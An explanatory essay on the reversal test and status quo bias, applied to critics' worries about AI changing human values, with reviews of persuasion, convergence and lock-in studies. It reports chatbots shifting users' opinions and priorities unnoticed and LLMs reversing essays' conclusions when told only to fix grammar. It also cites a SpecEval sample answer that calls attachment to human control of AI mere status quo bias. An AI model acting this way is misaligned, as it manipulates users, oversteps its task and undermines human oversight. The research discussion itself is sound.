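# The reversal test and status quo bias in judging value change caused by AI

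## What is the reversal test, and what does it detect?

The reversal test checks whether an objection to a change rests on status quo bias, the tendency to favour a state of affairs because it is the existing one. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised it in *The Reversal Test* for the debate about enhancing human intelligence, and they expected it to work for many other proposals to raise or lower some quantity. Someone who thinks that raising the quantity would be bad is asked whether lowering it would be bad too. If they say yes, they believe that the quantity is already at about its best level, and they ought to be able to say why. If they can't, there is some reason to suspect that they like the present level because it is the present one.

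The reversal test can be applied to some objections to AI's effects on human values. Suppose a critic says that AI will make social norms change faster than they do now, and that this would be bad because people need time to learn which norms work. To apply the test, we ask whether it would be good if norms changed more slowly than they do now. The test doesn't count against a critic who says yes, because they can consistently hold that norms already change too fast and that AI makes this worse. Many people would hesitate, though, because slower change also keeps bad norms in force for longer. Someone who thinks that faster and slower change would both be worse is committed to the view that today's pace is about right. That may be true, but people's need for time doesn't establish it, because that need is also a reason to slow down.

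### Bias and justified preference

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". On this definition the bias is always a mistake, though preferring the status quo is often reasonable. For example, a person may keep an old job because it pays better than the new one, and would choose it even if they had never held it.

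Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, offers a way to check whether someone prefers a state because it is the existing one. The check asks whether they would still prefer it if they learned that it was not. If they would, the preference is based on the state's other features. If they would not, it was based at least partly on the state being the existing one.

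The check can identify what explains a preference, but not whether the preference is an error. The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser give an example in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). The West German government had to move a small town to mine the lignite underneath it, and offered to rebuild the town in a similar valley nearby. Government specialists suggested scores of layouts, but the townspeople chose one extraordinarily like the old serpentine plan, which had grown up over centuries without any design. Samuelson and Zeckhauser count this as status quo bias, and people with no history in the town probably would not have chosen the same layout. But the residents may have wanted to go on living in something like the town they knew, which doesn't seem like a failure of reasoning. Bostrom and Ord use "status quo bias" only for mistaken cases, while Nebel uses it for the tendency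 itself and argues that it is sometimes rational.

### The psychological evidence

Bostrom and Ord use the experiments to argue that it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias in advance, not to show that any particular objector is biased. They reason that nobody can calculate the long-run consequences of a large social change, and that even a complete list of them would be hard to weigh. People therefore fall back on intuitive judgement, and a bias in that judgement can badly distort their conclusions.

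In the first experiment Bostrom and Ord cite, two groups of students filled out a short questionnaire. One group was rewarded with decorated mugs and the other with large Swiss chocolate bars. Everyone could swap by holding up a card with the word "Trade" on it, but about 90 percent kept what they had. Since the rewards were assigned at random, roughly half of the students should have been holding the one they would have liked less beforehand. Bostrom and Ord caution that the students may have grown fond of their mugs within minutes, and that acting on a new fondness is not an error. They therefore put more weight on two studies in which fondness is a less likely explanation.

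In one question, Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students at Boston University and Harvard to imagine an inheritance from a great-uncle and choose among four investments: a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students read that the inheritance was cash. Others read that a significant part of it was already in one of the four investments, and that the taxes and commissions on switching were insignificant. Each student saw only one version. Students were much more likely to choose an investment when part of the inheritance was already in it. The rest of the questionnaire included decisions by managers and government policymakers as well as private ones.

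Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrated the size of the effect by extrapolating it to an election, as a metaphor rather than a finding about voters. Two candidates who would otherwise split the vote evenly would finish at 59 to 41 percent in favour of the incumbent. With four evenly matched candidates, the incumbent would get 38.5 percent and each challenger 20.5. The bias was weaker when people had a strong preference and stronger when they had more options. This may be relevant to judgements about social change, where there are many options and few people have settled preferences, though the experiments did not test such judgements.

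In the other study, which concerned real circumstances, researchers surveyed California electricity consumers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The researchers asked each person to choose among six combinations of reliability and price, one of which was the person's current service.

| Group | Chose their own present service | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
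| High reliability | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Low reliability | 58.3% | 5.8% |

If reliable power were worth its price to most people, or not worth it, most households in both groups should have preferred the same service. But nobody had assigned these households to their service at random. Those with frequent power cuts may have arranged their lives around them, so that better service really was worth less to them. Bostrom and Ord grant that each study, taken alone, could have other explanations, but reply that further experiments have ruled out many of these, including transaction costs and the effort of thinking.

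One source of the bias is probably loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Bostrom and Ord illustrate it with a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one that offered a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another group saw the same two programmes described in terms of deaths (400 die for certain, or a two-thirds chance that all 600 die), and only 22 percent took the certain option. The outcomes are identical, but people measure them from a state where everybody is dead in the first version and from one where everybody is alive in the second. Almost any reform brings some gains and losses relative to the present, so people who measure from the present and overweigh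 losses will tend to reject reforms that are good on balance.

Status quo bias has held up fairly well in later experiments. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's scenarios with two online samples of 311 and 316 Americans, and registered their plans beforehand. They found strong support for the bias in the scenarios about investment portfolios, a budget allocation and a choice between college jobs, but no substantial support in the fourth, about choosing a wagon's colour. Krieger and Felder (2013), in *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes?*, also found the effect in a laboratory experiment on health insurance that compared people who had a default policy with a neutral control group.

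Xiao and colleagues also describe a car insurance case that resembles the electricity survey. Drivers in Pennsylvania started with a full right to sue, and 75 percent kept it when they could have given up part of it for a lower premium. Drivers in New Jersey started with a limited right, and only 20 percent paid more for the full one.

So the effect is real, at least when people choose for themselves among a few described options. Whether it also affects moral judgements about the future of a society is a further question. Bostrom and Ord presume that it does, because a bias that appears in so many kinds of decision probably affects ethical judgements too.

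### Reversing the experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked, indistinguishable from real ones, and asked whether anyone would plug in. Most people refuse. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 students given Nozick's scenario preferred reality. Many philosophers have concluded that people value contact with reality for its own sake, and that pleasure is therefore not the only thing that makes a life go well.

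Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario in a study published in 2010. He asked undergraduates to imagine a visitor who tells them that they have lived their whole life inside such a machine and offers to unplug them. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 percent wanted to return to their real life when the visitor told them nothing about it, compared with 13 percent when they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50 percent when they were really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have been living, whether or not it is virtual.

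The 13 percent is the best known of these numbers but the least informative, because anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison cell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* compares it with the large majority who refuse Nozick's original offer and attributes the drop to status quo bias. The Monaco version is more informative, because reality there offers both the truth and a more agreeable life, and half of the students still chose to stay where they were. Even this figure is imprecise, because each version went to only 24 students, according to Weijers (2018) in *Experience Machine Experiments*. The 50 percent is therefore twelve people, with a margin of error of about twenty percentage points either way.

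Another difficulty is that people who unplug leave behind everyone they have ever known. Not wanting to do that is a reason to stay, hardly a bias. Weijers tested how much relationships matter, this time with Nozick's kind of scenario, in which people start out in reality. Of 140 participants, 42 percent would enter the machine. Among 101 others, who were told that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own, the share was 68 percent. Some of what looks like a preference for the status quo is therefore a wish to stay with friends and family.

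Weijers had earlier tried to isolate the effect of the status quo. He had participants choose on behalf of a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, so that neither option was the existing one. About 55 percent favoured the machine, roughly 40 points more than with Nozick's original scenario. He later attributed 12 of those points to neutralising the status quo, and the rest to having participants choose for someone else and to removing distractions from the story.

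Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that De Brigard's design only moves the problem, since the machine becomes the existing state and any bias then favors it. He also objects that the machine in Weijers's version offers much more pleasure. When Rowland made the stranger's two possible lives equally happy, 73 of 81 participants said the stranger should choose the real one. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, still holds that the inverted scenario points to status quo bias and risk aversion. The most plausible reading is that people do care about reality, but that some of their refusal to plug in, perhaps a dozen percentage points, comes from thinking they are already in reality.

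De Brigard kept the same two options and switched which one was the existing state, much as Samuelson and Zeckhauser did with the portfolios. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test instead keeps the existing state fixed and considers changes from it in two opposite directions. It suits cases in which people can't convincingly be made to imagine already living in a different state.

### Why the present value is unlikely to be the best one

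Bostrom and Ord state the reversal test for a parameter, the quantity that a change would raise or lower. People who think that changing the parameter in one direction would have bad consequences overall should consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that this would also be bad overall, they have to explain "why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". If they can't, there is reason to suspect them of status quo bias.

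The burden falls on them because very few values of the parameter are local optima, meaning values from which every small change makes things worse. On a graph of how good the overall consequences are at each value, the local optima are the hilltops. Nearly everywhere else the graph slopes, so a small change in one direction makes things worse and a small change in the other makes them better. Someone who says that small changes in both directions would make things worse is therefore saying that the present value is a local optimum. Without some special reason, that would be a coincidence.

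The reversal test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord remark in a footnote, because a large step can make things worse in both directions even when the present value isn't very close to a peak. If a step of size *d* makes things worse in both directions, and *G* has no sudden jumps, there must be a peak less than *d* away. Suppose that *x* could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, that there is a single peak, and that nothing has drawn the present value towards it. With *d* = 1, the chance of being that close is at most 2 in 100. With *d* = 20, it can be as high as 40 in 100, so being that close would be no great coincidence. A critic who objects to slightly faster moral change therefore has more to explain than one who fears that AI will compress a century of moral change into ten years.

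The argument depends heavily on the assumption that nothing has moved the present value towards a local optimum, and that assumption sometimes fails. Bostrom and Ord themselves point out that if a person has the average level of welfare, any change in it, up or down, makes society less equal. That person's welfare is therefore at a local optimum with respect to equality, without any coincidence.

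Bostrom and Ord work through the case of cognitive enhancement at length. Suppose that a medically safe and affordable technique could raise human intelligence. Critics have said that the results would be bad on balance because cleverer people might get bored more quickly, compete harder or invent worse weapons, and inequality would grow if only some could have the treatment. Bostrom and Ord ask in response whether it would be good to use a safe method of *lowering* intelligence. Almost all of the critics would presumably say no. They must then hold that, of all the levels of intelligence people might have had, the present one happens to be a level where a change in either direction would make things worse. But if less boredom and weaker weapons aren't enough to make a loss of intelligence worthwhile, it is hard to see why the same considerations should be enough to rule out a gain.

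Bostrom and Ord consider four ways in which a critic could take up the burden.

- Evolution may already have tuned the parameter, as it probably has with the ratio of heart size to body size.
- The costs of moving to a better value may exceed the benefits, which is a respectable reason for the United States to keep its old units of measurement.
- The possible losses may be so much larger than the possible gains that it is prudent to leave things alone.
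- On a person-affecting view of ethics, what matters is benefit to people who exist or will exist anyway, so the prospect of different people with better lives may give no reason to act.

They argue that none of the four replies succeeds for intelligence, and they add a second version of the test, the double reversal test, partly to deal with transition costs and person-affecting ethics. Such replies can succeed for other traits. If someone proposed making everybody four inches taller, the cost of new clothes, buildings and vehicles would be a good enough reason to decline, because there is no obvious benefit to everyone being taller.

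### What a failed test is evidence of

A person fails the test if they judge change in both directions to be bad and have no adequate reason for thinking the present value is best. Nebel describes failure as good but fallible evidence that the person has status quo bias. Someone may fail without being biased, because they have absorbed a sound reason from long experience but can't put it into words. A biased person may also pass, by offering a good justification that had no part in forming their view.

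The usual critics of status quo bias would reject some justifications for keeping things as they are. Nebel lists several: that the present state has lasted a long time, that people have already put resources into it, that the losses from a change loom larger than equal gains, or that harm from doing nothing counts for less than harm from acting. If the critics are right to reject all of these, which is disputed, an objector who can offer nothing else is in much the same position as one who offers no justification.

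The test is also designed to detect only status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of a bias in favour of the new. Someone who welcomes every acceleration of social change because it is modern will pass the test, since they would call a slower pace bad and a faster one good.

When an objection to a change fails the reversal test, that doesn't show that the change is good. If the present value is not a local optimum, some small change would be an improvement, but the argument from coincidence doesn't show in which direction. The direction seems easy to determine for intelligence, because almost nobody believes that less of it would be better, but it is harder for other parameters. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because he wants parents to remain "open to the unbidden", seems to think that parents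 already have too much influence over what their children are like. Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may therefore pass the test.

They contrast him with the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body that had published a report with many misgivings about longer lifespans. The Council noticed that its misgivings might imply that people already live too long. It wrote that it would not favour shorter lives and did not regard the present lifespan as ideal, but it took the question no further. Bostrom and Ord wish it had, and they allow that it might have come to favour shorter lives, found an argument that the present lifespan is exactly right, or come to favour longer lives. The critic who worries about the pace of moral change has the same three options, and it isn't obvious in advance which one the critic would choose on reflection.

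## Which value changes are attributed to AI, and on what evidence?

Most objections to AI's influence on human values concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Critics expect LLMs to persuade people in individual conversations, to make many people write and think alike, and to reinforce people's existing views by repeating them back. Researchers have looked for all of these effects, but they have mostly measured things that are easier to observe than values, such as someone's opinion of a policy, the words they use or the topics they bring up. A value change, by contrast, is a lasting shift in what people care about, in the norms they enforce or in the aims their institutions serve.

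### Persuasion in conversation and writing

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with the control group, untrained people moved opinions by 4.7 points on average. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation on issues they had chosen. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points.

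The advantage seems to come from the volume of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached for eight hours on how to beat it. Across the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very closely how far opinions moved (R² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75). Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

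Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, 2,782 of the participants rated the same proposals again. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, people who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the control group did, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Participants averaged fewer than three conversations each, so it is still unclear whether the small lasting effects add up in people who use chatbots every day.

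An AI system can also change people's opinions without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to suggest text on one side of the question. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that participants with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it and, in a survey afterwards, more likely to hold that opinion themselves.

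*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this may happen. People who write alone search their memory for something to say. When a suggestion is already on the screen, they evaluate and elaborate on it instead, so the suggestion partly determines which ideas they consider. Afterwards they may infer what they believe from what they have just written. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues report the same kind of shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In both studies the survey came straight after the writing task, so the results provide little evidence of how long the new opinions last.

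### From opinions to values

A person can change their mind about a policy without changing their values. Someone who becomes convinced that the death penalty doesn't deter murder may turn against it because they still care about saving lives. Values are more general than opinions. Psychologists treat them as goals that guide choices in many situations, and are mainly interested in how a person ranks them.

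In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) also distinguish the ranking of values a person holds over years from the priorities active during a particular judgement. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, one after another. For each, participants wrote advice and filled out a standard questionnaire about their values. Before advising on the second dilemma, some participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other participants instead read a fixed list of AI-generated considerations.

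The people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, especially achievement and power, relative to obligations to others. They differed from the readers by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had shrunk to nearly zero. So a chatbot can shift the priorities people apply to a decision even when nobody has asked it to persuade them. In this case the shift didn't outlast the session, but it could still affect a decision made during the conversation.

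Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report a more durable effect. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young people read scenarios and rated on a nine-point scale how immoral the acts in them were. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed half of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, arguing for leniency if they had rated the act above five and for strictness if below five. They discussed the other half with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The table gives the average ratings of the 26 people with whom the chatbot argued for leniency on some scenarios and strictness on others.

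| What the chatbot did | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgement | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgement | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Avoided moral questions | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings right after the conversation and two weeks later did not differ significantly. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people give them a second time, so drift could also explain the effect. It would not show up in the bottom row, which averages high and low ratings together. Teng and colleagues say additional analyses rule this explanation out.

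Even if they do, the title claims more than the experiment measured. Participants rated the same scenarios they had discussed, and their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed only inconsistently. This is good evidence that an opinion about a few cases lasted two weeks in a small sample, but not that anyone came to rank fairness above loyalty, or the reverse. Lasting effects on reported values seem possible, since Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, done without a chatbot, that still had detectable effects after four weeks. But the exercises in that literature targeted values directly, and neither experiment with chatbots showed a change in anyone's long-term ranking of values.

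### Convergence

An effect that is small for each person could still matter if it moved everyone in the same direction. A chatbot's answers differ from user to user but reflect the same tendencies, so when many people accept some of its suggestions, their texts become more alike. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from an AI model raised the quality of individual short stories but made the stories more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found a similar loss of diversity in argumentative essays, according to the review in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026).

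Convergence can affect a text's position as well as its style. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an LLM. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher than among people without access. But participants chose how much to use the LLM, and those without a firm opinion may have used it more.

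A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. They had three LLMs revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using the expert comments the students had received. The students' own revisions had made small changes of meaning in many different directions. The LLMs made larger changes, mostly in one direction, and sometimes reversed an essay's conclusion when told only to correct the grammar. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which used an LLM to rewrite research abstracts, treats the resulting loss of diversity as an upper bound on what happens in practice, because most people use such tools more selectively.

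These results concern what people submit, which may not be what they think. The heavy users in the happiness experiment said that their essays were less in their own voice, so some of them may not have adopted the neutral position. Because speech is harder to outsource, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed unscripted podcast conversations for words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 percent above that estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15 percent below the estimate, around the time a newer model became free to use and "delve" became widely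 known as a sign of AI writing. Some other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed popular.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures using the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. So people pick up words from chatbots even when they aren't copying text. They can also drop those words later, and a change in vocabulary may not affect what people care about.

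The evidence for convergence outside the laboratory is weaker than it appears. Researchers often convert texts into lists of numbers called embeddings and track the average similarity between pairs of texts over time. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that some versions of this measure mostly track text length. One version had seemed to show that conservatives on Reddit began to sound more alike after late 2022. Cutting the same comments to 150 words instead of 10 raised the measured similarity by eight times the reported change.

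Liu and Shu also examined 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where the measure again showed convergence after ChatGPT's release. When they replaced each answer with a random one of similar length, regardless of date or topic, the same apparent convergence appeared. A corrected measure showed that conservatives and liberals in two Reddit forums converged between 2019 and 2022, but stopped before ChatGPT's release. Liu and Shu accept that the effect in Doshi and Hauser's experiment is real, but they criticize studies that infer a change in public discussion from a raw similarity score.

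Rahman and colleagues tested directly for convergence in values. All three chatbots moved participants' priorities in much the same direction, but neither participants' priorities nor their advice became detectably more alike. A shift in the same direction can leave the differences between people unchanged.

Whether a larger population would converge depends on how it uses AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) lists the relevant conditions, including how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' outputs are, how far each system adapts to its user and how often people act on its advice. Including people in a group also seems to help preserve diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which participants revised each other's stories. Groups of only AI models lost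 diversity, while mixed groups kept a better balance between creativity and diversity.

### Feedback between models and users

Developers train LLMs partly on what people write and on which answers they prefer. If earlier conversations with LLMs have already influenced people's views, the training data partly reflect the previous model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this could entrench existing beliefs. A user expresses a view, developers train a new model on many such views, and the model repeats the view to the user. The user takes this as independent confirmation, in effect counting their own opinion twice, and then expresses the view with more confidence. The next model learns from that.

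Qiu and colleagues set out the argument in a mathematical model. One AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each user keeps receiving new but imprecise evidence about it. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. The group is certain to end up with a false estimate if

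(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

and certain to reach the true one otherwise. The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows each time a belief travels from the users to the AI and back. If it is greater than 1, confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a constant rate, so errors from the beginning outweigh everything that people learn later.

With 100 users, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1 for lock-in to occur. This low threshold assumes that the AI gives each user the same weight however many users there are. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person's view usually falls as a group grows. If the AI instead gives all users together a weight of 1, so that λ₁ = 1/(*N* − 1), lock-in occurs only if λ₂ > 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than themselves. Some people may do so on some questions, but this is a much stronger assumption.

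The mathematical model also assumes that there is a correct answer and that people keep receiving evidence about it. Whether moral questions meet these conditions is controversial. If they have no correct answer, a population can't lock in a false value, but it could still become so confident in its present values that new experiences no longer change them.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 artificial users, all run on a small LLM, who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarised their opinions. On each of four controversial topics, the users ended up close together near one extreme. But the researchers had told these users how much to trust the authority, and no new evidence reached them during the simulation. The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement under conditions that favour it, but not that people would behave the same way.

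Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, which declined over time among users of GPT-4 but increased among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards all three times a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed individual heavy users, they estimated that new versions reduced diversity on all six measures, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant.

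Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and they don't know why diversity fell at those dates. Their measure also doesn't directly test the hypothesis. It counts the concepts people brought up, and people can discuss fewer topics without becoming more certain about any of them.

One link in the loop has direct experimental support. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot asked people whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then showed them a biased AI's answer. People changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. These were quick perceptual judgements, which may be easier to change than moral convictions.

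Giving each person a personalised AI wouldn't necessarily prevent entrenchment. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how writing style changes under repeated use of an LLM. In the model, writers move towards a common norm or settle into separate styles, depending on whether the LLM is shared or personal and whether it learns from its users. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues' condition for the lock-in of beliefs can hold even for a single user. A society could therefore remain diverse while each person's views became harder to change.

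### Institutional norms

There is much less evidence about institutions, and the best example among these studies comes from scientific peer review. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but a detection tool classified 21 percent of the 75,000 reviews for 2026 as LLM-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one human review and one LLM-generated review, and used an LLM to sort the strengths and weaknesses mentioned in the reviews. Human reviewers were 58 percent more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the LLM-generated reviews were 136 percent more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results. The LLM-generated reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13.

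Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences between papers can't explain this. A substantial share of reviews at this conference therefore applied different standards from the rest. But no one has shown that scientists now care less about clarity, and the conference has kept its rule against AI reviews even though many reviewers break it. Scientists' norms might also change if authors begin to write for LLM reviewers, but this is so far a conjecture.

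Abdulhai and colleagues also cite a finding by Hao and colleagues that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. This narrowing is closer to a change in what an institution pursues, although nobody may have wanted it. Broader claims rest mainly on arguments about incentives rather than on measurements like these. An example is the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which holds that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation.

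### Four kinds of objection

People may object to AI-driven value change because they think the new values are worse than the old ones. If chatbots permanently made people care more about their own success and less about others, many would consider that a loss, however it came about. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* objects on similar grounds to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind the raters liked. It argues that the method tends to favour the values of the socially dominant groups who design the models over other people's.

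A critic may instead accept where values are heading but think they are changing too fast, for example because laws, schools and families need time to adjust. There is little evidence that values are changing unusually fast. The word "delve" spread through podcasts in little more than a year, but these studies did not measure whether moral norms now change faster than they used to.

The opposite worry is value lock-in, a state in which prevailing values can hardly change any more. Qiu and colleagues propose one mechanism for it. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* also criticizes models for carrying values "frozen" at the time of their training. A critic can consistently worry about both rapid change and lock-in, because values might change quickly for a while and then become fixed.

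Finally, a critic may object that the change comes from an improper source, such as manipulation or the commercial interests of a few companies. This objection can apply even when the new values are better. Participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment found the chatbot that tried to change their judgements no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests they didn't notice its influence. If the number of claims affects persuasion more than their accuracy does, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, people can adopt a correct opinion for reasons that have little to do with its being correct.

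## What does the test say about common objections to AI-driven value change?

Writers on AI often accuse its critics of status quo bias, but they seldom run the reversal test to check. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson attributes people's readiness to treat AIs as alien partly to "simply fear of change". In a blog post from the same spring, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that cultures have long changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold within a century or so, so our descendants will soon have very different values even without AI. He thinks people who fear AI's values more than their descendants' can't explain much about why. One reader replied that they and many of their friends generally welcome new technologies but still think superhuman AI could well end the human race.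 That is a fair answer, because a general fear of change should also affect people's attitudes to other changes. Hanson doesn't simply favour change, either. In The Trajectory's interview *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made civilisations robust.

Critics of AI in health care point out that some models are less accurate for African American patients than for white ones. In *I. Glenn Cohen explains why we should scrutinize what is*, Cohen, a Harvard law professor, agrees that this is bad but asks whether doctors who work without AI do any better, since they may have biased assumptions of their own. He compares AI with present practice, while the reversal test also considers a change from present practice in the opposite direction.

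Status quo bias may affect how people judge technology. Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, ran four studies with 2,454 adults. In the first, they varied how old they said unfamiliar technologies were, and people judged a technology more favourably when told it was older than they were. In the other three, people's age when a real technology was new strongly predicted what they thought of it. Part of this preference may be reasonable, because people have had longer to discover the dangers of an older technology. The studies also didn't cover the values that people might come to hold because of a technology.

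Even a well-founded suspicion of status quo bias doesn't answer an objection. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines whether AI models follow written specifications of their behaviour, includes an example of a bad answer to a user who asks whether AI should take control of human affairs. The answer dismisses attachment to human control as "merely irrational status quo bias" without giving any reason to think it is irrational.

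### Running the test

To apply the test to an objection, we choose the parameter the critic expects AI to change. The result depends on whether the critic thinks the expected change and its opposite would each be good or bad.

| The change expected from AI | The opposite change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Good | No sign of status quo bias |
| Bad | Bad | The critic must explain why the present value is the best one nearby; failing that, there is reason to suspect status quo bias |
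| Good | Bad | No sign that the supporter welcomes change in any direction |
| Good | Good | The supporter must explain why the present value is the worst one nearby; failing that, there is reason to suspect a bias for novelty |
| Good or bad | Has no clear meaning | No verdict |

Bostrom and Ord state the rule only for two bad answers, but the same reasoning applies in reverse to two good ones. Peaks and valleys alternate on the graph of consequences, so the present value is about as unlikely to be at the bottom of a valley as at the top of a peak.

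### Too fast or too fixed

Some people fear both that AI will change moral norms too fast and that it will freeze them. If the parameter is the pace at which norms change, a freeze is the slowest pace. They therefore seem to think that both a faster and a slower pace would be bad, and that today's pace is about right.

But they aren't committed to that if they fear only large changes, because the best pace could be half or triple today's. We can get a clearer verdict by asking whether it would be bad if norms changed 10% faster, and whether it would be bad if they changed 10% more slowly. A critic who has no view on these small changes hasn't failed the test.

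A critic who objects to both slightly faster and slightly slower value change might reply that people need time to evaluate new norms but also need to get rid of bad ones. Like most arguments from a trade-off, this explains why some pace is best but not why the best pace would be today's.

A better reply is that the two fears concern different things. Suppose that a harmful norm spreads through a society at a steady rate over forty years, that its harm becomes clear after twenty, and that people then need ten years to abandon it. Only half of the society will have adopted the norm when the harm becomes clear. If AI shortened the spread to two years, the whole society would have adopted the norm eighteen years before then. If AI instead stretched the ten years of abandonment into a century, people would recognise the mistake in time but be unable to correct it quickly. A critic can consistently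 fear both outcomes, because the speed at which people adopt norms is separate from the speed at which they abandon them, and the critic wants adoption to be slower and abandonment to be quicker.

The critic still has to answer the test for each of these speeds. If all norms became easier to abandon, so would the norms against slavery and torture, which many people would not want. They might prefer that only harmful norms become easier to abandon, but whatever causes such a change may affect good and bad norms alike. A critic who wants norms to stay as easy to abandon as they are now must still explain why.

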